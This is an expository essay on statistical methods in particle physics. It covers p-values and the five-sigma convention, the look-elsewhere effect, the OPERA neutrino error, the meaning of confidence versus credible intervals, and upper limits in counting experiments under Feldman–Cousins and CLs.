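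In 2016 the American Statistical Association published a statement with six principles for using p-values. Lytsy and colleagues summarize several of them: a p-value is neither the probability that a hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance produced the result, it does not measure the size of an effect, and it is not reliable evidence on its own. The association did not recommend a universal threshold. In 2019 an editorial in one of its journals urged scientists to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". Some readers took this for official policy, so the association's president convened a task force to clarify. In 2021 the task force defended p-values and significance tests as important tools that scientists should keep, provided they apply and interpret them properly. Statisticians still disagree about how much to rely on p-values, even though they agree on what a p-value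 means.

### The look-elsewhere effect

Interpreting a p-value correctly also requires accounting for how many places the physicists searched. If they look for a new particle in 100 separate mass ranges, chance has a 0.13% probability of producing a 3 sigma excess in any given range, but a 13% probability of producing one somewhere in the search. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They distinguish the local p-value, the probability of an excess that large at the mass where it appeared, from the global p-value, the probability of an excess that large anywhere in the search. The global p-value divided by the local one is the trial factor.

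People are easily fooled by random fluctuations. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* describes how physicists in Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley in the 1960s used a computer program that mixed a real graph in with a hundred simulated ones containing no signal. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

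In a real search the mass varies continuously, and an excess at one mass also raises the count at nearby masses, so physicists can't simply count the places. Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells devised the method that they now commonly use instead. It starts with simulations that contain only background. For each one, the physicist draws a curve of q, the square of the significance, against mass, and counts how often the curve rises through some low level c₀. The average number of crossings, N(c₀), then gives the global p-value for an observed peak of height c:

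p(global) ≈ p(local) + N(c₀) e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

Low crossings are common, so about a hundred simulations are enough. In an example by Gross and Vitells, the curve rose through 0.5 an average of 4.34 times. A 4 sigma peak has a height of 16, so the second term is 0.0019. The local p-value is 0.00006, counting both tails because this test is sensitive to deficits as well as excesses. The trial factor is therefore about 30, and the peak's global significance is only 3.1 sigma. When ATLAS announced the Higgs boson, a trial factor of about 100 reduced the significance from 5.9 sigma to 5.1.

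No calculation can settle how far "elsewhere" extends. A student may count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of the laboratory could count every analysis done there. By convention, physicists use the range of the published search and rely on the 5 sigma threshold to cover the rest.

The look-elsewhere effect was important in the best-known false alarm of the LHC. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of about 750 GeV, where the Standard Model predicts no particle. The local significance in ATLAS was as high as 3.9 sigma, which means that, without a new particle, the chance of an excess at least that large at that mass was about 1 in 21,000. Allowing for the range of masses and widths that ATLAS had searched reduced this to 2.3 sigma, or 1 in 93. CMS had 2.6 sigma locally and about 1.2 globally. Neither result was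 close to a discovery, but the two excesses were hard to ignore because they were at nearly the same mass, and theorists wrote more than 500 papers about possible explanations. In August 2016, with nearly five times as much data, neither experiment found any sign of a particle, and the excess turned out to have been a statistical fluctuation.

A Bayesian analysis also has to account for the many masses at which a peak could have appeared. The Bayes factor does this by averaging the likelihood over the range of masses the particle might have had, which the analyst has to choose. A theory that allows a wide range therefore gains less support from a peak at one mass.

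### When the model is wrong

More data averages out random fluctuations but not systematic errors, which shift every measurement in the same direction. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, 730 km away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the estimated systematic uncertainty was 7.4, which combine to about 10 and make the result a 6 sigma effect. Because the experiment measured a single quantity, there was little need to correct for having searched for an effect in many places.

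Few physicists believed that OPERA's neutrinos had outpaced light. Relativity had passed every test for a century, and neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light. Those neutrinos had much lower energies, but if they had outpaced light by the same proportion as OPERA's seemed to, they would have arrived about four years early. The OPERA team did not claim to have overturned relativity, and asked others to examine the measurement. It also repeated the experiment with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same result. In early 2012 the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which made the neutrinos seem about 73 nanoseconds too early, and a faulty clock that partly offset this error. The repeat experiment had not revealed the bad connection because its signals travelled through the same cable. After corrections, the neutrinos' speed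 agreed with that of light.

The p-value of about one in a billion correctly described how often random errors of the estimated size would produce such a shift, but it did not account for a loose cable. A Bayes factor calculated without considering the cable would have the same problem. With a total uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds, a shift of 60 nanoseconds is about 66 million times as probable if neutrinos really arrive 60 nanoseconds early as it is if they travel at the speed of light. Even someone who gave the early arrival one chance in a million beforehand would end up 98% sure of it.

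To avoid this, a Bayesian has to include an unknown fault as a third hypothesis. Suppose someone assigns a prior of 1% to a fault of about the right size, and a prior of one in a million to neutrinos travelling that much faster than light. Both hypotheses explain the data about equally well, so the fault remains about 10,000 times as probable. Physicists reasoned in much this way. But the prior for an unknown fault is a guess, and the calculation doesn't show where to look for the fault.

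Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, considers an analysis dominated by systematic uncertainty. If physicists have underestimated that uncertainty by a factor of two, an apparent 5 sigma effect is really 2.5 sigma, and the p-value is about 20,000 times larger. He repeats Cousins's recommendation that they calculate how much larger the systematic uncertainty would have to be to reduce a result to 5 sigma, and then ask whether such an error is plausible. For OPERA's original result, it would have to be about 35% larger.

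### What p-values are good for

Defenders of p-values can accept all of this. Any method fails if its model is wrong, and p-values can help reveal when a model is wrong. A Bayes factor needs at least two hypotheses, but a physicist who suspects that a background model is wrong may not know what is wrong with it. Cowan and Lista describe goodness-of-fit tests for this situation, which measure how well data agree with a hypothesis without reference to any alternative. A very small p-value from such a test is a reason to look for an explanation.

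Such tests still require choosing what counts as disagreement. D'Agostini points out that a standard goodness-of-fit test showed nothing surprising in the CDF data, even in the region of the bump, where the p-value is about 0.16. CDF reached 3.2 sigma with a different test. This can be legitimate, since a test designed to find bumps is better at finding them than a test for any kind of disagreement. But it means that an alternative hypothesis often influences a p-value even if it does not appear in the formula.

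A second defence is that physicists don't treat p-values as probabilities of hypotheses when they decide what to believe. *Higgs discovery two years on* (2014), another post on Error Statistics, emphasizes that the Higgs result rested on extensive cross-checks and bounds on the effect size as well as a p-value. Cowan and Lista state that belief in a new process also depends on its plausibility, confidence in the model behind the p-value, and the look-elsewhere effect. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* calls the automatic use of 5 sigma a myth, and quotes a standard frequentist statistics textbook that advises a very strict threshold for rejecting a hypothesis one firmly believes.

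### Is an adjusted threshold a prior?

Six days after the Higgs announcement, the statistician Tony O'Hagan sent some deliberately provocative questions to a mailing list of Bayesian statisticians on behalf of his colleague Dennis Lindley. He argued that the extreme five-sigma threshold made sense only if the Higgs boson was very improbable beforehand or a false announcement would be disastrous, and neither seemed true. More than 30 people replied, including several physicists. In *Higgs Boson*, O'Hagan summarizes their reasons for the threshold: a false claim would damage the field's credibility, physicists search in many places, and many things can go wrong in an analysis. One reply cited the pentaquark, a claimed particle that had reached 5.6 sigma before its discoverers withdrew the claim. Lyons called the rule "an unfortunate tradition" in his own reply, reproduced in *more on statistical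 reasoning and higgs* (2012).

Lyons would replace the single threshold with one that varies by type of search. For each type, he lists the surprise a discovery would cause, its impact, the look-elsewhere effect and the systematic uncertainties, and suggests a number of sigmas to start a discussion. Physicists demand more evidence for claims they find hard to believe, which he calls a "subconscious Bayes' factor". One can test whether his thresholds simply reflect prior probabilities by calculating the prior each would imply. The last column below gives the prior at which 99% of a search's positive results would be real if it used that threshold, had 80% power, and chance were the only source of error.

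| Search | Suggested threshold | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly, as the Standard Model predicts | 3 sigma | 1 in 7 |
| Higgs boson | 5 sigma | 1 in 28,000 |
| Supersymmetry, a theory with a partner for every known particle | 7 sigma | 1 in 6 billion |
| Neutrinos faster than light | more than 8 sigma | less than 1 in 13 trillion |

The order of these priors agrees with what physicists found plausible, but their sizes do not. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) notes that most particle physicists would have bet on the Higgs boson well before they had direct evidence for it, so hardly anyone can have given it a prior of 1 in 28,000. They also gave single top quarks a probability much higher than 1 in 7. The thresholds must therefore reflect plausibility, the harm of a false claim, and a margin for mistakes in the analysis.

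So an adjusted threshold partly acts as a prior, and *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* accepts that a lower threshold for expected discoveries is "ultimately a Bayesian" choice. The adjustment has some advantages over an explicit prior. It leaves the p-value unchanged, so readers can apply their own threshold, and the false-alarm rate is known if the model is correct. But a single number of sigmas doesn't show how much of the threshold reflects doubt about the claim and how much reflects possible mistakes, which call for different remedies. A higher threshold is a reasonable response to an implausible claim, but it protects poorly against an error such as a loose cable, because with enough data a fixed error can reach any number of sigmas.

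O'Hagan calls the 5 sigma rule a "fudge" for this reason. He thinks physicists would gladly announce a discovery if they could rigorously justify being 99.99% sure of it, and that they use 5 sigma because they cannot. He concedes that a proper Bayesian analysis would be very demanding, and that the hardest part would be quantifying everything that could go wrong. Lyons suggests the simpler change of publishing the local and global p-values and dropping the threshold. Results of 4.9 and 5.0 sigma would then look much the same, and a result of 8.0 would look very different, but he doubts that physicists would give up a fixed rule for what counts as a discovery.

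## Why a 95% confidence interval need not deserve 95% confidence

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. If that is all one knows about an interval, 95% is a reasonable credence that it contains the true value. But anyone who has the interval usually has the data too, and the data may show that this interval is more or less likely than average to contain the true value. Physicists who know that a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis may still assume that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) call this inference from the method's success rate to a single interval the "fundamental confidence fallacy".

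A deliberately useless method illustrates the problem. Someone measures an unknown quantity twice and reports an interval containing every number if the first reading is larger, and no numbers otherwise. Either reading is equally likely to be the larger, so the interval contains the true value half the time, which makes the method a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet nobody who has seen the readings should have 50% credence that the interval contains the true value, because it either certainly does or certainly doesn't.

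### Jaynes's impossible interval

In 1976 the physicist Edwin Jaynes, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, published an example in which a more sensible method also fails. *How long will my machine last?* (2023) quotes his description of the problem. A chemical inhibitor protects a device from failure for a time θ. When the inhibitor runs out, which nobody can observe directly, the device starts to fail at random, on average one hour later. The probability density of a failure at time t is

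p(t | θ) = e^(−(t − θ)) if t ≥ θ, and 0 if t < θ

Three identical devices fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours, and the manufacturer wants a 90% interval for θ, the time before which no device can fail. Astronomers face the same problem when they estimate the start of a neutrino burst from the arrival times of the few neutrinos they detect. Loredo's *Bayesian Inference for Astrophysics* uses the 1987 supernova as its example.

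Since failures occur on average one hour after θ, a natural estimate of θ is the average failure time minus one hour, or 13 hours. Under the exponential law, the average of three failure times exceeds θ by between 0.15 and 1.83 hours in 90% of samples, and no shorter range has the same probability. Subtracting those numbers from the observed average of 14 gives a 90% confidence interval from 12.17 to 13.85 hours.

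This method has exactly 90% coverage. But no device can fail before θ, and the first device failed at 12 hours, so θ is at most 12 hours and every value in the interval is impossible.

A Bayesian multiplies the three densities to get the likelihood, which is proportional to e^(3θ) up to θ = 12 and zero after that. With a uniform prior, 90% of the posterior lies in the (ln 10)/3 = 0.77 hours before the first failure, so the shortest 90% credible interval runs from 11.23 to 12 hours.

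The data also show how much to trust the confidence interval in other samples, because its success rate depends on the gap between the average failure time and the first failure time.

| Gap between average and first failure | Share of 90% intervals that contain θ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 98% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 1.5 hours | 62% |
| 1.8 hours | 8% |
| 1.83 hours or more | 0% |

The gap in Jaynes's data is 2 hours. Gaps above 1.83 hours occur in 2.7% of samples, and the method always fails in those samples. Its overall success rate is still 90% because it succeeds more than 90% of the time in many others.

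A frequentist can reply that the fault lies in using the average, since the first failure time contains all the sample's information about θ. The first of three failures comes within 0.77 hours of θ in 90% of samples, which gives a confidence interval from 11.23 to 12 hours. This is the same as the credible interval and less than half as long as the original. The reply is correct, and a competent frequentist would report the shorter interval. But both confidence intervals have 90% coverage, so coverage cannot explain why one is more believable than the other.

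### Two readings from a uniform distribution

Morey and colleagues use an older example to show that choosing a method that is better by frequentist standards does not always solve the problem. Rescuers need to find the hatch at the midpoint of a 10-metre submersible lost under water. Two bubbles rise from random points along the submersible's length. Each is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so they come from opposite sides half the time. The stretch between the bubbles is therefore a 50% confidence interval for the position of the hatch.

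If the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, the interval certainly contains the hatch, because neither bubble can start more than 5 metres from the hatch and so they must have come from opposite sides. If they are a smaller distance d apart, their midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of length 10 − d centred on the hatch. The interval contains the hatch when this midpoint is within d/2 of the hatch, so the success rate is d/(10 − d). That is 25% for bubbles 2 metres apart and 5% for bubbles half a metre apart.

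Statisticians call such groups of outcomes recognisable or relevant subsets. The data show which group an outcome belongs to, and the success rate in that group differs from the stated one. Here a quarter of all pairs of bubbles are at least 5 metres apart, and the interval always succeeds for these pairs. It succeeds a third of the time on average for the other three-quarters, which brings the overall rate to 50%.

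Neyman's theory ranks intervals with the same coverage by how often they exclude false values. By this standard, the best interval for the hatch is nearly the same as the one above. It differs only when the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, when it leaves out positions too far from one bubble to be possible. It still contains the hatch 5% of the time when the bubbles are half a metre apart and 100% of the time when they are far apart. A reader who sees only the interval cannot tell these cases apart. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres give an interval from 1 to 1.5, and so do bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres, which leave no other position possible.

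A Bayesian with a uniform prior would report the middle half of the positions that the bubbles allow. This interval contains the hatch 50% of the time, whatever the distance between the bubbles, but it ranks lower in frequentist theory. For bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres, it runs from −1.1 to 3.6, while the shorter interval runs from 1 to 1.5. Anyone who gave both intervals 50% credence would have to give zero credence to the positions that are only in the longer one. Yet the bubbles are just as probable if the hatch is in one of those positions as if it is between 1 and 1.5.

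Fisher thought that recognisable subsets matter for inference. A frequentist can account for them by counting only repetitions where the bubbles are as far apart as those observed, and choosing an interval that contains the hatch in half of these. This gives the same interval as the Bayesian's, but without a prior. It works because the distribution of the distance does not depend on where the hatch is. A simple counting experiment has no such quantity to hold fixed, because its only result is the count, whose distribution depends on the signal.

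Recognisable subsets also occur in routine statistics. For example, Student's t interval, the textbook interval for an average when the spread of the data is unknown, contains the true value more often when it is wide than when it is narrow.

### What defenders of confidence intervals reply

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised a similar objection. Suppose a reading X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ. The standard 95% interval for θ runs from X to 20X, so a reading of 10 gives an interval from 10 to 200. If we also know that θ cannot exceed 15, the interval includes every possible value and deserves 100% credence. Mayo (1981) replied in *In Defense of Neyman-Pearson Theory*, questioning whether a two-sided interval suits the problem once θ has an upper bound.

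This defence is much like the one against Jaynes's example, that a better choice of interval avoids the absurdity. Mayo did not claim that the better interval would deserve 95% credence. In a passage that Morey and colleagues quote, Mayo traced the misunderstanding to a desire for intervals to provide "something which they cannot legitimately provide", a degree of belief that the value lies in a particular interval. Porter likewise accepts that physicists ultimately want to know the parameter's value, but considers it futile to look for one interval that serves as both a description of the measurement and a statement of what to believe.

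A more hostile reply, *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018), asks how likely it is that a group of psychologists would discover a fundamental flaw in the interpretation of confidence intervals after 80 years. But the statistician Arthur Bowley had raised the objection in 1934, when Neyman presented confidence intervals. He asked whether the confidence was a "confidence trick", because it did not give the chance that the true value lay within the limits.

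Mayo and Porter agree with the critics that 95% coverage does not justify 95% credence in a particular interval, but disagree with them about whether an interval without that meaning is useful. Physicists do ask what their own data imply about a model, and Biller and Oser (2014), in *Another Look at Confidence Intervals*, think they should use methods designed to answer that question rather than be told to stop asking it. Morey and colleagues recommend credible intervals with a stated prior, or the whole likelihood or posterior. They advise anyone who still reports a confidence interval to say how it was constructed and to warn readers if it does not match a credible interval.

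### How scientists read confidence intervals

In the 1998 poll about the LEP bound on the Higgs mass, D'Agostini asked physicists, in person and by email, what they would tell a science journalist or a government official about how confident one could be that the Higgs boson was heavier than 77.5 GeV. Most said there was a 95% probability that it was. A few gave an answer closer to the correct one, that simulations of a 77.5 GeV Higgs boson would match the data only 5% of the time. Others declined to answer, one because "it is going to be difficult".

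The poll was informal. D'Agostini did not report how many people replied or how many gave each answer, and asking for an explanation suitable for a journalist may have encouraged loose language. The poll therefore can't show how common the misreading was among physicists, but it shows that even members of the LEP teams made it.

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 442 students, all in psychology, six false statements about a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. One was that the true mean had a 95% chance of being inside that interval. Respondents accepted about 3.5 of the six on average, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?*, compared with an expected average of three if they had tossed a coin for each statement. The researchers did hardly any better than the students, who had not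 yet studied statistical inference.

Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected in 2016 that some of the statements are true under certain interpretations. A respondent might use "95% probability" as shorthand for the success rate of the method. Morey and colleagues answered that such lenient readings do not fit the theory behind confidence intervals. A questionnaire with only false statements also can't distinguish people who misunderstand intervals from people who tend to agree with any statement. Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana repeated the study, including some statements they considered correct, and got very similar results, so a tendency to agree is a less likely explanation. Neither study tested physicists.

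### Has a 95% limit ever been wrong?

If physicists could be 95% sure of every 95% limit, about 5% of those limits should turn out wrong. In 2000 D'Agostini asked why, of the several thousand limits physicists had published from searches in recent decades, "nothing has ever shown up on the 5% side".

He gave no tally, and limits can fail. In the first of the three kaon searches that Cousins discusses, the true branching ratio turned out to be more than twice the published upper limit. That was a 90% limit, so it does not strictly contradict a claim about 95% limits, and the search was unusual because theory already required a signal.

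In most searches for new particles the signal may well be zero. If it is, an upper limit of zero or more cannot be wrong, so the coverage is 100%, which is consistent with Neyman's guarantee of at least 95%. Suppose physicists carry out 2,000 searches without background, and only 20 of them have a real signal, with a mean of 4 events each. A 95% upper limit for one of those 20 is wrong only if the search records no events, which has a probability of 1.8%. We should therefore expect about 0.4 wrong limits among all 2,000, and it would be unsurprising if there were none.

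The record is therefore not evidence against coverage, but it does count against having 95% credence in each limit. Someone who gave every limit a 5% chance of being wrong would consider it fair to bet $1 that a limit was wrong for a chance to win $19. If they made this bet on 2,000 searches and no limit failed, they would lose $2,000.

Lower bounds on a mass can deserve more than 95% credence for a similar reason. D'Agostini found that a uniform prior on the Higgs mass roughly reproduces LEP's lower bound of 77.5 GeV, but only if the prior excludes masses too heavy for LEP to produce. The heaviest mass LEP could produce was just a few GeV above the bound. If it was 5 GeV above and the uniform prior extends to 200 GeV, the credence that the mass exceeds the bound rises to at least 99.8%. If the prior extends to 1,000 GeV, the credence is about 99.97%. The exact figure depends on the prior,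 but including the heavier masses can only raise the credence, because the search could not rule them out.

### When confidence and credible intervals agree

Many everyday measurements justify reading a confidence interval as a credence. D'Agostini compares them to inferring where a hunter is in a forest from the position of his dog. If the dog has a 50% chance of being within 100 metres of the hunter, most people would say that the hunter has a 50% chance of being within 100 metres of the dog. That inference is correct if the hunter was equally likely to be anywhere in the forest and the dog has no preferred direction.

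A measurement whose errors follow a bell curve of known width σ has the same symmetry. The likelihood of a true value μ, given a reading x, is proportional to

e^(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

The bell curve's formula doesn't change if the reading x and the true value μ trade places. Readings fall within 1.96σ of the true value 95% of the time, and with a uniform prior, 95% of the posterior probability lies within 1.96σ of the reading. Loredo calls this agreement a coincidence, since one calculation averages over readings that might have occurred and the other over possible true values. He thinks bell curves are so common in statistics that the coincidence misleads people's intuition about other cases.

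The prior only has to be nearly constant where the likelihood is appreciable. A prior based on an earlier measurement of the same precision doesn't meet this condition. If the earlier result was 2σ from the new one, the credence in the new 95% interval drops to 91%, and if it was 4σ away, to 48%. In practice, a 4σ disagreement would also make a physicist suspect a fault in one of the experiments.

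The agreement also fails near a physical boundary. A particle's mass cannot be negative, but random errors can make the measured value negative. Zech notes in *Confronting classical and Bayesian confidence limits to examples* that a 90% interval may then contain no allowed value, and upper limits in counting experiments have a related problem.

As counts grow, the Poisson distribution approaches a bell curve, and confidence and credible intervals converge. For five events, the 90% confidence interval for the mean count is 1.97 to 10.51, while a uniform prior gives a 90% credible interval of 2.61 to 10.51. For 100 events, the intervals are 84.1 to 118.1 and 85.1 to 118.1, a difference few physicists would care about.

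Perezgonzalez (2017), commenting on the paper by Morey and colleagues, suggests that the distinction may make no practical difference when people assume uninformative priors. That is true of measurements like the last one. But Morey and colleagues point out that the match must be proved for each method. In the submersible example, a uniform prior gives a very different interval from the one that frequentist theory ranks best.

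Physicists in the 1990s had both kinds of limit on the mass of the Higgs boson. Direct searches gave a lower limit, and precise measurements of other particles, whose properties depend slightly on the Higgs mass, gave a 95% upper limit. The precise measurements produced a roughly bell-shaped likelihood in the logarithm of the mass, and D'Agostini accepted that with a uniform prior in that logarithm one could be 95% sure of the upper limit. The direct searches excluded masses on one side only, and he did not think their 95% could be read that way. Physicists nevertheless reported both limits at the "95% confidence level".

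## Upper limits when a search finds nothing

If a search has no background and records no events, the 95% upper limit on the signal is 3.0 events. Neyman's construction limits the mean of the total count, s + b, where s is the expected signal and b is the expected background. Physicists therefore subtract b, so the limit on s after an empty run is 3.0 − b, which is 2.0 for b = 1 and 0.5 for b = 2.5. Once b exceeds 3.0, the construction excludes every value of s, including zero. With b = 3.5, a count of zero has a probability of only 3% even if there is no signal, so it falls outside the acceptance range for every s.

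The coverage guarantee holds even though some runs give an empty interval. If there is no signal, 97% of runs with b = 3.5 record at least one event and give a correct limit. The other 3% give an empty interval, which is wrong. But physicists who get an empty interval know it is wrong, just as the manufacturer in Jaynes's example knew that every value in the interval was impossible.

A limit of 0.5 can do more harm because it looks like a precise result. Suppose two teams run equally efficient detectors for the same time, one with no background and one with b = 2.5, and neither records an event. The team with background publishes a limit six times as strict, even though its experiment is poorer.

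The lectures *Statistics for Particle Physics* (Cowan, 2026) present this case as a dialogue. With b = 2.5 and no events, the upper limit on s at the 90% level is −0.2. A physicist complains that everyone knew s could not be negative before the expensive experiment began. A statistician replies that the method covers the true value only 90% of the time, and "this was clearly not one of those times". The physicist then wishes they had used the 95% level, which gives 0.5, and notices that a level of 91.7923% would give 0.0001. Anyone who could choose the level after seeing the data could publish as strict a limit as they liked.

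Cowan judges such a limit by comparing it with the limits the same experiment would usually set if there were no signal. For b = 2.5, these limits are as follows.

| Events recorded | Probability if there is no signal | 95% upper limit on s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 21% | 2.24 |
| 2 | 26% | 3.80 |
| 3 | 21% | 5.25 |
| 4 | 13% | 6.65 |
| 5 or more | 11% | 8.01 or more |

The median of these limits, which physicists call the expected limit, is 3.80. The mean is 4.44, about nine times the limit from an empty run.

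Cowan and Lista point out that physicists who run many searches are bound to publish some limits of this kind. Some hypothetical particles are so heavy that an experiment would almost never produce one, so its data would look the same whether or not they exist. A test at the 95% level can still reject such a particle in up to 5% of experiments, even though the physicists had almost no chance of detecting it.

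### What zero events imply about the signal

Punzi, in *A stronger classical definition of Confidence Limits*, argues that an empty run should give the same limit on s for any expected background. In such a run, neither signal nor background events occurred. Because the two are independent, the absence of background tells physicists nothing about s. Only the absence of signal is informative, and a team without background learns the same thing from its own empty run.

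The likelihood gives the same answer. The probability of no events is

P(0 | s, b) = e^(−(s + b)) = e^(−s) × e^(−b)

When a run records no events, the expected background b contributes only a constant factor e^(−b) to the likelihood, which cancels in the ratio of likelihoods for any two values of the expected signal s. An empty run is about 0.05 times as probable if s = 3 as if s = 0, whether b is 0 or 100. Once the detector records an event, b matters, because a high background makes it easier to explain the event without a signal.

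Zech illustrates the point with a garden of apple and pear trees. The owner looks out before dawn, sees no fruit on the grass, and concludes with 90% confidence that fewer than 2.3 apples fall per night on average. His wife, a classical statistician, tells him to lower the limit by subtracting the pears that usually fall. He objects that there are no pears on the grass. When the sun comes up, they can tell apples from pears, so the subtraction is no longer needed and the limit returns to 2.3, even though the grass is still bare. Pia Astone and Guido Pizzella, who worked on gravitational-wave searches, made the same objection in 2000 to limits that fall as the background rises.

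### Feldman and Cousins's intervals

Feldman and Cousins (1998), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, wanted to remove empty intervals while keeping Neyman's construction. They also wanted to end flip-flopping, their term for looking at the data before deciding whether to publish an upper limit or a two-sided interval.

Feldman and Cousins imagine a Physicist X who measures a quantity that cannot be negative, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. X publishes a 90% upper limit if the reading is below 3 and a 90% two-sided interval otherwise. Suppose the true value is 2. In 10% of runs, the reading is more than 1.28 too low, and X's upper limit falls below the true value. In another 5%, the reading is more than 1.64 too high, and X's two-sided interval lies entirely above the true value. X's coverage is therefore 85%,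 even though every interval came from a valid 90% table.

Feldman and Cousins replace the two tables with one set of acceptance ranges, so that the data decide whether the interval has a lower end above zero. To build the range for a given s, they calculate a ratio for each count n:

R = P(n | s, b) / P(n | s_best, b)

Here s_best is the allowed value of s that makes n most probable. It equals n − b, or zero if n is less than b. Counts enter the range in order of R, highest first, until their total probability reaches the required level. Their worked example is the 90% range for s = 0.5 with b = 3.

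| Count | Best allowed s | Probability at the best s | Probability if s = 0.5 | Ratio R | Order of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.61 | 6th |
| 1 | 0 | 14.9% | 10.6% | 0.71 | 5th |
| 2 | 0 | 22.4% | 18.5% | 0.83 | 3rd |
| 3 | 0 | 22.4% | 21.6% | 0.96 | 2nd |
| 4 | 1 | 19.5% | 18.9% | 0.97 | 1st |
| 5 | 2 | 17.5% | 13.2% | 0.75 | 4th |
| 6 | 3 | 16.1% | 7.7% | 0.48 | 7th |
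| 7 | 4 | 14.9% | 3.9% | 0.26 | left out |

The counts from 0 to 5 have a total probability of 86%, so 6 must be added, which brings the total to 93%. An ordinary upper limit leaves zero out of this range because its probability is only 3%. Feldman and Cousins keep it because no allowed value of s makes an empty run much more probable. The interval also can't be empty. For any count, the best-fitting s has a ratio of 1, so the range for that s includes the count.

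The unified approach prevents flip-flopping but makes some limits looser. For a normally distributed measurement of exactly zero, the 90% upper limit rises from 1.28 to 1.64. *Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* (2007) notes that many experimenters adopted the method, but warns that people can misunderstand what it achieves and proposes alternatives. Cowan and Lista mention one possible misunderstanding, which is to read a 95% interval that excludes s = 0 as a claim of discovery. An interval can exclude zero long before the evidence reaches 5 sigma, so physicists who publish one must explain that they are not claiming a discovery.

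Feldman and Cousins's limits still tighten as the expected background b rises. With no events, the 95% limit is 3.09 for b = 0, 1.78 for b = 2.5, and 1.54 for b = 5. In their tables the limit levels off, reaching 1.47 at b = 15, although Punzi states that it eventually falls to zero. Zech shows that a team can get a worse limit after improving its experiment. With b = 3 and no events, the 90% limit is 1.08. If the team then doubles its beam, eliminates the background, and again sees nothing, the limit is 2.44. Because the signal would now be twice as large, this is equivalent to a limit of 1.22 in the original experiment.

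This problem arose in 1998 at KARMEN, a neutrino experiment in England that was looking for one type of neutrino changing into another, as LSND, an experiment in the United States, had reported. Its physicists expected about 2.9 background events and recorded none. Feldman and Cousins's method gave a 90% limit of about 1.1 signal events, although the average limit for such an experiment, if there is no signal, is 4.4. Taken at face value, the limit ruled out most of what LSND's result suggested. But with an expected background of 2.9 and no signal, an experiment records no events 5.5% of the time, and KARMEN's complete data later contained 15 events, close to the 15.8 expected from background.

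Feldman and Cousins anticipated objections to the falling limit and wrote that they typically rest on "a misplaced Bayesian interpretation of classical intervals". The limit falls as b increases because an empty run becomes less probable for every s. In their view, this seems wrong only to people who want the interval to describe the probability of s given the data. They still recommend that a team with fewer events than its expected background also publish the average limit for an experiment like its own with no signal. For two events with b = 3.5, the team would report a 90% limit of 2.7 and an average limit of 4.6.

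The reply shows that the falling limit does not violate coverage, but one can object to it without assuming a prior. Punzi considers classical methods the only reasonable choice for nearly all physics measurements, and still finds the falling limit hard to accept. Zech argues from a principle he considers generally accepted in science, that two measurements containing the same information should give identical results. A strict frequentist can answer that the two empty runs are not equivalent, because the experiments could have produced different data. But if readers need the average limit to judge a result, they cannot tell from the published limit alone how much the experiment was able to exclude.

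### Intervals that exclude likelier values

Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, raise a different objection: Feldman and Cousins's interval can exclude one value while including another that makes the reading less probable. Suppose the reading is 1.70, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value cannot be negative. The 95% interval then runs from 0.06 to 3.66. It excludes zero, whose likelihood is 24% of the maximum, but includes 3.6, whose likelihood is 16% of the maximum.

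This happens because the method trims the acceptance range differently depending on the true value. If the true value is zero, the range includes every negative reading, because no other allowed value explains a negative reading better. The method therefore trims the whole 5% from the upper end, and the range ends at 1.64, just below the reading. For a true value of 3.66, the method trims 2.5% from each end, and the range begins at 1.70.

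Evans and Zheng argue that an interval meant to represent evidence must never include a less likely value while excluding a more likely one. They acknowledge that confidence intervals were not designed to represent evidence, so a frequentist can accept the example and deny that it shows a mistake. Their own intervals avoid the problem but require a prior. The objection matters most to readers who treat the ends of a published interval as the limits of what the data support.

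Punzi found that the ratio can also depend on details of no practical importance. A detector might very rarely misfire and give a reading in an extremely narrow range, whose position depends on the true value. Misfires can be so rare that physicists would ignore them, yet the probability density in that narrow range can be as high as the peak of the ordinary bell curve. The best explanation for a strongly negative reading is then a misfire at one particular true value. Every other value has a much lower ratio than before, and the interval shrinks to almost nothing around that value. Physicists would have to know even the rarest behaviour of their detector exactly to use the method safely.

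### Dividing by the background probability

CLs, the ratio behind LEP's final Higgs bound, handles an empty run more simply. In a counting experiment it compares two probabilities of recording n events or fewer:

CLs = P(n or fewer | s + b) / P(n or fewer | b)

When a run records no events, CLs is e^(−(s + b)) divided by e^(−b), which equals e^(−s). This falls to 0.05 at s = 3.0, so the 95% limit is 3.0 whatever the value of b. Punzi's argument implies the same limit.

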